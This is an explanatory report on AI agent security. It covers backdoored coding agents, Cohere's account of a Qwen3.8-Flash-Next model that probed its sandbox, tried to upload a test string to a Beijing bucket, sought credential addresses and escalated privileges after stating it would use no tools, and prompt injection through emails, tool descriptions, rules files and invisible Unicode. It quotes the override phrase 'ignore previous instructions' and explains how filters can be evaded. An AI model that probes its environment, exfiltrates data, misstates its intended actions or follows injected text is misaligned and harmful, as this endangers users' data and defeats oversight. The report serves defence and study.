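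These success rates are not recall figures for a scanner. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one. The sandbagging game did include honest models, but Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, counting a practice round, and one blue team are too few for any statistical guarantee. Agents stronger than Haiku 4.5 may do better, since Haiku often failed to use its tools well or to follow up on their results.

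### Coding agents and hidden actions

A backdoor can make a coding agent run commands as well as write bad text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report published on 12 November, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. The danger arises in post-training, when a company adapts an existing model to its own work, often with data or weights from elsewhere. Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi worked on both the report and Microsoft's trigger scanner.

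The trigger may simply be the project the agent is working on. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes demonstration models that correctly repair security flaws in ordinary projects. When the code comes from the Linux kernel, they repair the flaw but also add a harmless line that records the word "Hacked". The models recognise the kernel from its file names and coding style, so there is no secret phrase to search for. A buyer who tested them on other projects would see only correct repairs.

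Monitoring an agent's actions avoids having to guess the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoored agents that misuse a tool and don't mention it in their reply to the user. A monitor that checked the tool calls, without access to the model, caught every malicious call in the evaluation, with a false positive rate of 1.73%. The researchers had built these backdoors too, so the monitor may miss malicious calls from other backdoors.

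Another defence is to compare a model with an earlier copy. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons, with no retraining. Advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to inspect the weights. But in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and reports his view that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. That comparison would not reveal a backdoor already in the original.

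## The Qwen upload attempt of October 2026: backdoor or training accident

In those tests, the researchers knew which models had a backdoor because they had put it there. Someone investigating a released model may have only some odd behaviour, with no record of how it got into the weights. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, describes such a case. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, was testing a model from the Chinese company Alibaba when the model tried to upload a file to a storage address in Beijing.

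Anyone can download and run the model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Willison's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes it as an early preview of the design of Alibaba's Qwen4, with 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active at a time. Many companies run downloadable models on their own servers because they assume that their data then cannot leave the company. Cohere presented the incident as evidence against that assumption.

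### What the model did

The test was CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents the work of a security analyst. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the task was to write a rule that detects when someone uses curl, a common file-transfer tool, to download a malicious script and then runs it. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no tool calls.

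Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and read the settings that the machine uses to look up internet addresses. Finally, it tried to upload a short test string to a bucket (a named storage area) on Alibaba Cloud and to check whether the upload had worked. The attempt failed because Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection.

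Cohere reported that this behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere said it could not tell whether the upload attempt was deliberate or a leftover from training (AsiaOne, *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, 2026). Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October (Cornelißen, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 2026).

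### How many trials a rare behaviour needs

A tester needs about 300,000 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000. At that rate, a company that tried the model on 10,000 calls before adopting it would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing an upload attempt, and would probably have reported a clean result.

Cohere's normal re-run is weak evidence for the same reason. If the behaviour occurs at random once in 100,000 calls, a single re-run will almost always look normal. The re-run does count against a backdoor triggered by something in the prompt itself. If such a trigger worked 90% of the time, the re-run had only a 10% chance of looking normal, so the normal result divides the odds of that kind of backdoor by about ten.

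The rate of upload attempts is also uncertain. Cohere released only one trace (the record of a run). If that was the only attempt seen in 100,000 calls, the true rate could plausibly be from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could see up to 100 attempts. The wider range gives about 3 to 560 a week, and even that assumes the service's tasks resemble Cohere's tests.

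### Where each experiment starts

Cohere investigated what triggered the upload by giving the model the beginning of its own command hundreds of times and letting it write the rest. Constantin reports that in 23% to 36% of these completions, the model wrote the internal address where cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere regards this as an attempt to take credentials, although its sandbox contained none.

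Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share that named a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was a file service run by Alibaba. The first increase is to be expected, since a download command needs an address and any model that knows the tool would probably supply one. The rise in watchlist hosts is more interesting, but some of it would follow from the model writing more addresses.

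On 29 October, the security company Check Point published its own experiment, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), which replayed the moment of the upload 64 times. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) explains that the replay gave the model the recorded command up to the end of the test string, so it had to write the destination next. The 64 completions contained 52 different host strings, including some that looked like local machines and some invalid addresses.

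The 64 completions contained 52 different hosts, so no host can have appeared in more than 13 of them, or about 20%. A backdoor built to send data to one fixed address should have produced that address far more often. However, the count does not show how many hosts belonged to Alibaba, because one cloud company can have many host names. Cornelißen reports that an Alibaba Cloud host was the most frequent destination in Cohere's own completions, and that a set of 64 generated addresses also included hosts at Amazon and Microsoft.

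None of these completions can measure how often the model decides to upload something. The probability of an upload to a particular host h is a product of two others:

P(upload to h) = P(upload starts) · P(host is h | upload starts)

Check Point's replay estimates only the second factor, because the upload command has already begun in every trial. The 64 completions would look the same whether the first factor was one in 1,000 or one in a billion. According to Wes, Check Point acknowledges this limit.

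| Experiment | Text the model started from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's benchmark runs | The task | Fewer than one upload attempt in 100,000 calls |
| Cohere's re-run | The task | A correct detection rule |
| Cohere's completions | The start of a command | Internal key address in 23–36% |
| Cohere's completions with the save option | The start of a download command | A web address in 92% |
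| Check Point's earlier replay | A check for available transfer tools | The order of two tools' names changed how often a curl network command followed |
| Check Point's later replay | An upload command without its destination | 52 different hosts in 64 completions |

Only the first two rows concern what the model does when nobody has started a command for it. Cornelißen notes that the script Cohere released also begins just before the web address and runs no commands, so other researchers cannot use it to check the rate. They would have to run the original task from the beginning a very large number of times.

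### Did the action start, and where was it directed?

Wes separates four questions: whether the model started an upload, where it directed the upload, whether any data left, and whether someone intended it to happen.

The evidence that the model started an upload is good, though it comes from one company. Cohere released the trace, the model's raw tokens and the script. The trace ends before the result of the call, but that matters little for showing that an upload was started. Cohere says the model made the original attempt without a supplied command, unlike the later completions.

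Some critics accept that the upload attempt happened but dispute that the model went beyond its task. Franzen quotes several security and AI specialists who think the model may have been trying out network activity to test its rule. One, who writes detection rules professionally, compared this with establishing a baseline before checking what a rule blocks. Franzen replies that the task asked only for a rule, and that the rule concerned downloading and running a script, not uploading a file. A test of the rule would more naturally have imitated the download. The critics' explanation could be right if the model was testing carelessly, but the upload would still have been outside the assignment.

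The recorded destination was a storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. Nobody has established who controlled it, if anyone did. VentureBeat later sent a request to the same address and received an error indicating that the bucket did not exist. The bucket may have existed during Cohere's test, or the model may have made up the name. Alibaba Cloud rents storage to outside customers, so an address there does not show that Alibaba itself would have received the file. Several critics compared the incident to a US model writing an address on Amazon's cloud storage service.

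### Did any data leave?

No data left Cohere's sandbox, and the attempted upload contained nothing sensitive. Franzen points out that the model had listed files and read network settings beforehand but did not include the file list or the settings in the upload. The incident is therefore not an example of a model stealing data.

On a machine with ordinary network access, the request could have reached Alibaba Cloud, though the service would presumably have refused the file if the bucket did not exist. A later command could have contained real data, but Cohere's evidence does not show that the model has ever sent any.

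### Was it planted?

An observation is evidence of a backdoor only if it is more likely when someone planted the behaviour than when the model picked it up by accident. Several of the most striking details are weak evidence either way because both explanations predict them.

The Beijing address is one of these. A company that planted a backdoor might direct data to servers it controls. But a company that trains agents on its own cloud may also leave its addresses in the training material, and a model can memorise and repeat them. Cohere mentions training environments and third-party tools as possible sources. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer quoted by Franzen, asked whether people would be equally suspicious if a future Cohere model wrote an address from Cohere's own training systems.

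The low rate also fits both explanations, since an attacker would want a backdoor to fire rarely in tests, and a stray habit from training would also appear rarely. A backdoor that fired at random once in 100,000 calls would be of limited use to an attacker, who could not choose when it acted. One that the attacker could trigger deliberately would be more useful, but nobody has reported finding such a trigger. Trigger searches offer limited help here, because the largest models in the published test of Microsoft's scanner had about a ninth as many parameters as this model.

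The strongest evidence for a backdoor is probably the sequence of actions. The model inspected its environment, found a transfer tool, sent a harmless string and checked whether it had arrived. An intruder might do the same to test whether data could get out before sending anything valuable. The model had also written that it would use no tools, which could be a sign of concealment. But Cornelißen, citing The Register, reports that the same reasoning described an earlier conversation that had never taken place. The model may have been confused about what it was doing, or continuing something that resembled a training exercise.

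The variety of destinations in Check Point's replay favours an accident. So does the effect of the order in which the two transfer tools were named, since it suggests that small changes in wording influence whether the model writes a network command. Neither result rules out a backdoor, because an unreliable backdoor could produce many wrong addresses, and a trigger could depend on wording that the replay changed or left out.

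Cohere also found risky behaviour in a separate offline test, where the model tried to create a disk in the machine's memory without administrator rights and, when this failed, tried to obtain those rights inside an isolated part of the system. A backdoor for uploading files would not explain this. Training that rewarded the model for getting around obstacles in a sandbox could explain both this and the upload attempt, although nobody has shown that Alibaba trained it that way.

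The published evidence fits a training accident somewhat better than a backdoor. Adam Karvonen, an AI safety researcher quoted by Franzen, also guessed that the attempt was a training artefact. This is still a guess, because nobody outside Alibaba has traced the behaviour to particular training examples. Even proof that someone had planted the behaviour would not show that Alibaba did it, since an outsider might have poisoned some of the training data.

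### What is missing

Cohere has not published the same tests on other models, including its own. If models from Meta or OpenAI also write unrequested network commands about once in 100,000 calls, and tend to name American cloud services, Qwen's behaviour is a common fault of AI agents. If they never do so in several million calls, Qwen's behaviour needs a more specific explanation. Cohere has a commercial interest in which explanation is right, because it competes with Alibaba and presents its own models as a safer choice for governments. It has also announced plans to acquire AISLE, the company that built the demonstration models that tamper with Linux kernel code.

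Alibaba could provide better evidence than any outside test. It could search its training data for the bucket's name, find out who registered the bucket, and publish records of how it trained the model. A match in ordinary training logs would be strong evidence of an accident, but finding no match would be less informative, because the model could have assembled the address from parts of other addresses.

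A company can decide whether to use the model without knowing the intent behind the attempt, because an accidental upload of customer data does the same damage as a deliberate one. Wes recommends not giving the model broad freedom to act until someone has investigated further. Cornelißen advises logging every tool call, including blocked ones, because Cohere noticed the attempt only through its record of blocked calls. Someone monitoring only the model's stated reasoning would have read that it was not going to use any tools.

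## Prompts and configuration files that carry instructions

An agent whose weights contain no backdoor can still do harm because of something it reads. A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and any emails or web pages its tools return. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C describes recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV. The model may obey because nothing enforces a boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text.

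### From an injected sentence to promptware

Researchers call such text promptware when it is written to work as malware. The word dates from at least 2024, when Ben Nassi and two colleagues used "PromptWares" in the title of a paper (listed in *SoK*, a 2025 survey of prompt security). In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. The attacker sends the victim an email or calendar invitation with instructions in its subject line. The assistant reads the instructions only when the victim asks about upcoming meetings, and may then follow them, for example by switching on a boiler, opening the windows of a smart home or starting a video call that shows the victim.

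*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides such attacks into seven stages and applies the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column shows the number of listed incidents that include each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The model reads the attacker's text | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to disregard its safety training or operating rules | 33 |
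| Reconnaissance | The model finds out which files and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays where the model will read it again | 17 |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The model does what the attacker wanted, such as sending out data | 36 |

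No attack had more than five stages, and those from 2023 had only two or three. The paper reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in its abstract but at least 15 in its introduction. Its list of attacks supports the higher figure. Most of the 36 attacks are demonstrations by researchers, so the growth in stages is much stronger evidence of what attackers could do than of what criminals are doing.

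### Where the instructions sit

Attackers can easily plant instructions in emails, invitations and shared documents, since anyone can send one. The text can stay in a mailbox for months and take effect whenever a search retrieves it for the agent. Instructions in stored memory are more dangerous, because an assistant that saves notes about its user loads them into every conversation. Brodt and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration in which a web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check a public site for new commands.

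Agents also read descriptions of their tools. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, each service supplies the descriptions of its own tools, and a malicious service can add instructions to them. The 36 incidents include an MCP service that obtained agents' conversations this way.

Coding assistants read rules files, which sit in a project's folder and contain standing instructions, such as to run the tests after every change. Anyone who can edit the project can edit these rules, and an assistant loads them whenever a developer opens the project with it. Settings files can also name commands to run, as in the May 2026 attack that gave a coding agent a malicious start-up command. *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), from Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, reports agent skills with similarly lasting effects,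 which change what an agent will do the next time it starts.

Instructions need different checks depending on where they appear. A settings file has a fixed format, so a scanner can list every command in it. In an email, an instruction addressed to an AI model is suspicious in itself. But rules files, tool descriptions and skills are supposed to contain instructions, so finding one there isn't suspicious in itself, and the scanner has to assess what the instruction would do. "Upload the build log to this address" could be a company's normal procedure or an attempt to steal data, and the file might look the same in both cases.

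A company can scan a project folder once before opening it, but an agent's mailbox changes every day. Detectors for prompt injection therefore usually run while the agent works and check each tool output before the agent reads it.

### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detectors look for known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that pattern rules did no better than 35% to 45% on subtle injections in three public collections with more than 8,000 attacks in total. David C warns against relying on blocked phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

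Trained classifiers are small enough to run on everything an agent reads, but most accept only a limited length of text. If a detector reads at most 512 tokens and isn't set up to split longer documents into sections, a clean result for a long email covers only its opening.

A second language model can also act as a judge. The judge receives the user's request and the tool output, and has to answer yes or no to whether the output is steering the assistant towards something outside that request. The detector can turn the model's probabilities for the two possible answers into a score:

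score = P("Yes") / [ P("Yes") + P("No") ]

VirusTotal (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash for a more open-ended version of this task. The model reads a whole skill, including its scripts, and summarises what the skill does, regardless of its description. A model used as a judge can interpret wording that no rule anticipates, but it has to read the attacker's text, which may also contain instructions aimed at the judge.

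The fourth kind looks for invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character on a computer, includes some that most programs do not display. *Scary Agent Skills*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, shows how someone could use them to hide instructions in a genuine OpenAI skill. A person who opened the file would see nothing unusual, but some models, including versions of Gemini, Claude and Grok, can read the characters as instructions.

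VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) shows that hidden instructions appear in malicious skills as well as in demonstrations. It follows the company's analysis of 35,878 skills. The technique has also spread beyond AI. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, report that senders of phishing emails now use invisible characters to keep email filters from recognising words.

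A scanner can find every invisible character in a file, because this requires checking only the text, not predicting what a model will do with it. Some of these characters have legitimate uses, such as in compound emoji and Persian spelling, so the scanner should show the reviewer what it found instead of rejecting every file that contains them. The check misses instructions hidden in other ways, such as ordinary characters in white on a white background, or instructions in an image or sound recording, which aren't stored as characters.

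### Scores that change with the benchmark

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how well 15 detectors and two judges work on the material that agents read. Two of the three benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate office assistants and customer service agents, and come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and saved the outputs, which were certain to be harmless. He then planted published attacks in the simulated data and ran the same calls again. Any output that changed contained an injection. The third, BIPIA, places attacks in emails, tables and answers about code.

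The table shows some of the results. The false alarm figures come from running each detector at its normal threshold on harmless AgentDojo outputs, and a task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's outputs. For the recall figures, Liu set the threshold separately on each benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless texts.

| Detector | Outputs wrongly flagged | Tasks stopped | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
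|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | Not reported | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

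On the BIPIA benchmark, a clean result from the prompt injection detector PIGuard divides the odds of an injection by about 20. On the AgentDojo benchmark, at the same false positive rate, it divides them by only 1.01, so it is practically no evidence that an injection is absent. Someone who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would have picked one of the worst for AgentDojo.

PIGuard's training data largely explain the difference. They include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks that Liu used for testing. They also include 53 of the 62 attacks that he planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 56% of those containing other attacks, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text looked different. Horizon-Labs was trained on material that resembles tool outputs and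 did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks.

Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, found a similar effect across 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Linear probes trained on a model's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 on test prompts from the same collections as the training prompts, and 0.912 on prompts from a collection they had never seen. Another classifier correctly identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. A detector can therefore learn that texts resembling one company's emails are harmless without learning much about attacks.

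All these tests used fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues get past most published defences, so the test results are upper limits.

### False alarms add up over a task

An agent may read dozens of tool outputs while it carries out one request. If a detector wrongly flags each harmless output with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that it interrupts a task with k outputs is

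1 − (1 − f)^k

AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 outputs each. ProtectAI v2 has a false-alarm rate (f) of 30.1% per output, so the formula predicts that it would stop 71% of tasks, close to the 69% that Liu measured. Even if f were 1%, an agent that read 100 outputs would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. One of the outputs that PIGuard wrongly flagged was a message confirming a password change.

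Raising a detector's threshold is not always a good way to reduce false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on harmless text about security topics. Detectors trained specifically on injections flagged 38% and 47% of it, while two general safety classifiers flagged 15% and 18% but caught far fewer attacks. Two fine-tuned detectors gave about a third of the texts they wrongly blocked an injection probability above 0.9. A threshold high enough to let those texts through would also let through many attacks.

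### A filter weaker than the model it guards

Better training data might fix many of these errors, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some would remain. The proof covers a filter that screens each prompt before it reaches the model and must run much faster than the model. The filter's designer can query the model while building the filter but cannot read the model's weights.

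Their main theorem is that, for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter of this kind can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The filter's recall is then practically equal to its false positive rate, as with the undetectable backdoors.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a long calculation. Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed one in 1996, in which the solver has to find

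s = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, and "mod n" means keeping the remainder after division by n. The solver starts with r and squares it t times, taking the remainder each time. With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the solution is 4. Each squaring needs the previous result, so more computers do not speed up the work.

The puzzle's creator has a shortcut because they know that 33 is 3 × 11. They can replace the exponent 2^5, or 32, with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. That remainder is 12, and 2^12 also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The shortcut saves nothing in this small example. But if t were a trillion and n had several hundred digits, the creator would need only a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else would need a trillion squarings.

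In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, which makes the request look like random data. A language model normally chooses at random among the words that could come next. The attacker uses the encrypted request to make those choices instead, producing a prompt that looks ordinary and harmless. The model that receives the prompt works out which choices produced it, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter can recover the choices too, but they look random without the puzzle's solution, which it does not have time to find.

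Anyone who could factor n quickly could also solve the puzzle, so a large quantum computer would break this version. Ball and colleagues note that newer time-lock puzzles rely on a form of learning with errors, a lattice problem that cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem guarantees only that a model with this vulnerability exists. The model must already contain the procedure for unpacking the request, because if the procedure were in the prompt, the filter could read it too. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and that people use filters because they don't fully trust the model. For an ordinary model from a trusted developer, the theorem alone is little reason to expect undetectable prompts. It matters more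 for a model from an unknown source, which may contain a backdoor anyway.

A milder version of the same gap already affects real systems. Most of the classifiers Liu tested have fewer than 600 million parameters, while the models they protect can be hundreds of times larger. Brodt and colleagues describe attackers who encode a request so that the large model can decode it but the filter cannot.

A filter as capable as the model would close this gap, but it would cost about as much to run. Ball and colleagues also ask how the filter's owner would know it was safe, and why anyone with a trustworthy system that capable would still use the untrusted model.

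A filter with more computing power than the model also fails if the attacker and the model share a secret key, provided that one-way functions exist. Filters that read the model's answers can also fail, but only where harm is difficult to judge. For example, a long business plan might quietly exclude certain groups of customers. Checking an answer for a stolen password is much easier, and the theorem does not show that such a check must fail.

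### Why SQL injection was easier to fix

Software developers have dealt with a similar-looking problem called SQL injection. Websites use a language called SQL to send commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a form that asks for something like a name, and the database runs it. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database then never treats the name as a command, so nobody has to recognise malicious names.

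David C argues that prompt injection may never have a fix like the one for SQL injection, because a model has no separate channel for data. Developers can mark untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, but both methods only make the model less likely to follow instructions in that text. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. Brodt and colleagues also reject the comparison with SQL injection, but they do so because its damage usually stays within the database, whereas an injected prompt can make an agent misuse any tool or account it can reach.

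Filters still have some use, because most attackers do not have a specially built model or a time-lock puzzle. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) found that a public ProtectAI classifier caught 88.8% of attacks with a false positive rate of 7.0%. Meta's first Prompt Guard caught slightly more, 90%, but flagged 69% of harmless texts, including ordinary how-to guides. A clean result from the ProtectAI classifier therefore cut the odds of an attack to about an eighth, while one from Prompt Guard cut them to about a third. These figures probably apply mainly to obvious attacks, because none of the three ProtectAI versions in Liu's study caught more than about 30% of attacks on any benchmark at a false positive rate of 1%.

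After Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks, Google introduced several defences, including content classifiers, confirmation requests for sensitive actions and stricter handling of web links. The researchers had rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, and estimated that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. That estimate is an expert rating of the defences together, so it does not show how much the classifiers contributed. David C recommends products whose makers explain how they reduce the risk of prompt injection over products claimed to stop it, and puts more weight on limiting what the agent can do.

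A filter can also reveal an attack that it fails to stop. Suppose an attacker sends ten differently worded emails to an agent, and the agent's detector has an independent 82% chance of catching each one. There is an 86% chance that at least one gets through, but the detector will almost certainly flag another. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, and advises companies to log failed tool calls so that they can respond before an attempt succeeds.

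## Scanners on public hubs for agent skills

A hub that distributes agent skills can inspect each one before anyone installs it, whereas a filter on an agent's mailbox has to judge new text as it arrives. Inspection became urgent in early 2026 because of attacks on the hubs, mainly on ClawHub. ClawHub is the public hub for OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps.

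### The ClawHub campaign

*ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi judged 341 malicious and traced 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates the discovery to 1 February. By 16 February the hub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count had reached 824. Other companies' figures differ. Unit 42, a threat research group, cites a Bitdefender report that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed carried malicious payloads.

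Most of the skills offered something ordinary, such as cryptocurrency tools (111), YouTube utilities (57) or automatic updaters (28), and 29 had names that imitated ClawHub's own command-line program. The documentation looked professional, but it listed a "prerequisite" that the user had to download and run first, which was malware. The Mac version stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows version came in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners can't open.

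A skill of this kind may contain no malicious code, only a sentence telling someone to install a program from elsewhere. Six of the 341 worked differently. Two had a backdoor hidden among hundreds of lines of working code, and another posed as a weather tool while sending the agent's stored credentials to an outside address. Koi later found malicious skills that posed as security scanners.

### What the hubs adopted

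ClawHub's first response was to bring in VirusTotal. Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* dates the announcement to 7 February. According to OpenClaw, the hub packs a skill's files into one archive and computes a fingerprint from its contents. If VirusTotal has already assessed an archive with that fingerprint, the hub gets the result at once. Otherwise it uploads the archive for VirusTotal's Gemini model to assess. The hub approves a skill automatically if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious. The announcement warned users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

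Hubs have since added scanners designed for skills. According to Yang and colleagues, ClawHub also runs NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and a rule engine of its own. The hub skillmd.com uses SkillSpector and Cisco's Skill Scanner, and skills.sh uses three commercial services whose code is not public. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files.

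### From a skill folder to a verdict

ClawHub's own engine is purely static. It checks every readable file against rules for behaviour such as credential theft and prompt injection. Each match has a severity, and the engine converts the matches into a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. A scan takes about a twentieth of a second. The engine labels a skill clean if no rule matches, so it would catch a skill whose last step uploads a spreadsheet for "validation" only if it had a rule that matched that wording.

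SkillSpector also starts with rules, but three language-model analysers then read each file for particular problems, such as a mismatch between what the skill claims to do and what it does. Next, a language model reviews all the findings against the file and keeps only those it confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6. The program adds up the severity scores of the remaining findings and multiplies the total by a set factor if the skill includes executable scripts. If the result reaches a threshold, the recommendation is "do not install".

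AI-Infra-Guard uses a language-model agent that can open and search the skill's files. The agent first gathers context about the project, then compares the description with the implementation and lists suspicious findings with evidence for each. In a third stage, it rechecks the findings, drops those it considers false alarms and merges duplicates. The skill starts with 100 points and loses some for each remaining finding. AI-Infra-Guard doesn't give a final verdict, so Yang and colleagues treated a score of 60 or lower as a block. One high-severity finding or two medium-severity ones are enough to lower the score that far.

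### Six detectors on the same skills

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a test of these three scanners, along with Cisco's scanner and two community tools that no hub had adopted. One of the community tools, skill-vetter, is a skill that guides a coding agent through a security review.

The test used 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven collections. The researchers removed duplicates, rechecked the labels of skills found on real hubs, and left out skills that were merely risky or whose purpose was unclear. They ran each scanner that uses a language model with three different models, and the table shows its results with the model that gave the highest F1.

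| Detector | Method | Used by a hub | Malicious caught | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | Rules | Yes | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | No | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | Yes | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | Yes | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent with GPT-5.4 | Yes | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Agent with Qwen3.6 | No | 93.0% | 6.3% |

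The best detector overall was therefore one that no hub uses. A clean result from skill-vetter lowers the odds that a skill is malicious by a factor of about 13, compared with only 1.08 for ClawHub's own engine. A clean result from ClawHub's engine therefore gives very little reassurance, although every skill it blocked was malicious.

The engine's low recall mostly reflects real failures to identify harmful behaviour, even though Yang and colleagues counted only its "malicious" verdicts as detections, not its "suspicious" ones. Only 10 of its 820 misses included a finding that identified the harmful behaviour. In nearly all the others, the rules did not cover the behaviour or the attack was written in ordinary English.

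A more expensive model did not always help. Replacing Qwen3.6 with GPT-5.4 raised skill-vetter's recall slightly, to 94.6%, but skill-vetter flagged 30.8% of benign skills with the new model. The cost per skill rose from about a tenth of a cent to 51 cents.

### Threats recognised and then let through

To find out why the detectors failed, Yang and colleagues read the reports and logs behind the errors, including 2,790 findings that had contributed to false alarms. In 36% of these findings, the detector flagged a skill for reading credentials, settings or other local data, though the skill often had a normal reason to do so. For example, detectors blocked a telephone-booking skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it. Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might exploit, such as a network request, usually with no sign that an attacker could control its input.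 In some findings, an incomplete inspection was counted as evidence of malice.

When rule-based scanners missed a malicious skill, it was mostly because they failed to detect the attack. Detectors that use a language model often identified the attack but passed the skill anyway. This accounted for 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the detector and excluding mislabelled skills.

In skill-vetter's case, the agent had recognised the harmful content in 151 of 177 misses. In 92 of these it dismissed the threat because the skill contained no executable code, even though the instructions told someone to run a program from elsewhere or described the harmful action in words. By that reasoning, many of the fake prerequisites in the ClawHub campaign would pass. In 19 others the agent accepted the skill on a condition. For instance, it noticed that one skill downloaded and ran unverified code,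 and advised the user to remove that part or check the code first, but it still passed the skill unchanged.

In 324 of its 412 misses, AI-Infra-Guard made a relevant finding but dismissed it. The most common reason, in 120 cases, was that the problem was outside its scope. For example, it found instructions that would bias an agent's valuation of companies but classed them as a compliance matter. In 29 cases, the final report left out the finding without explanation.

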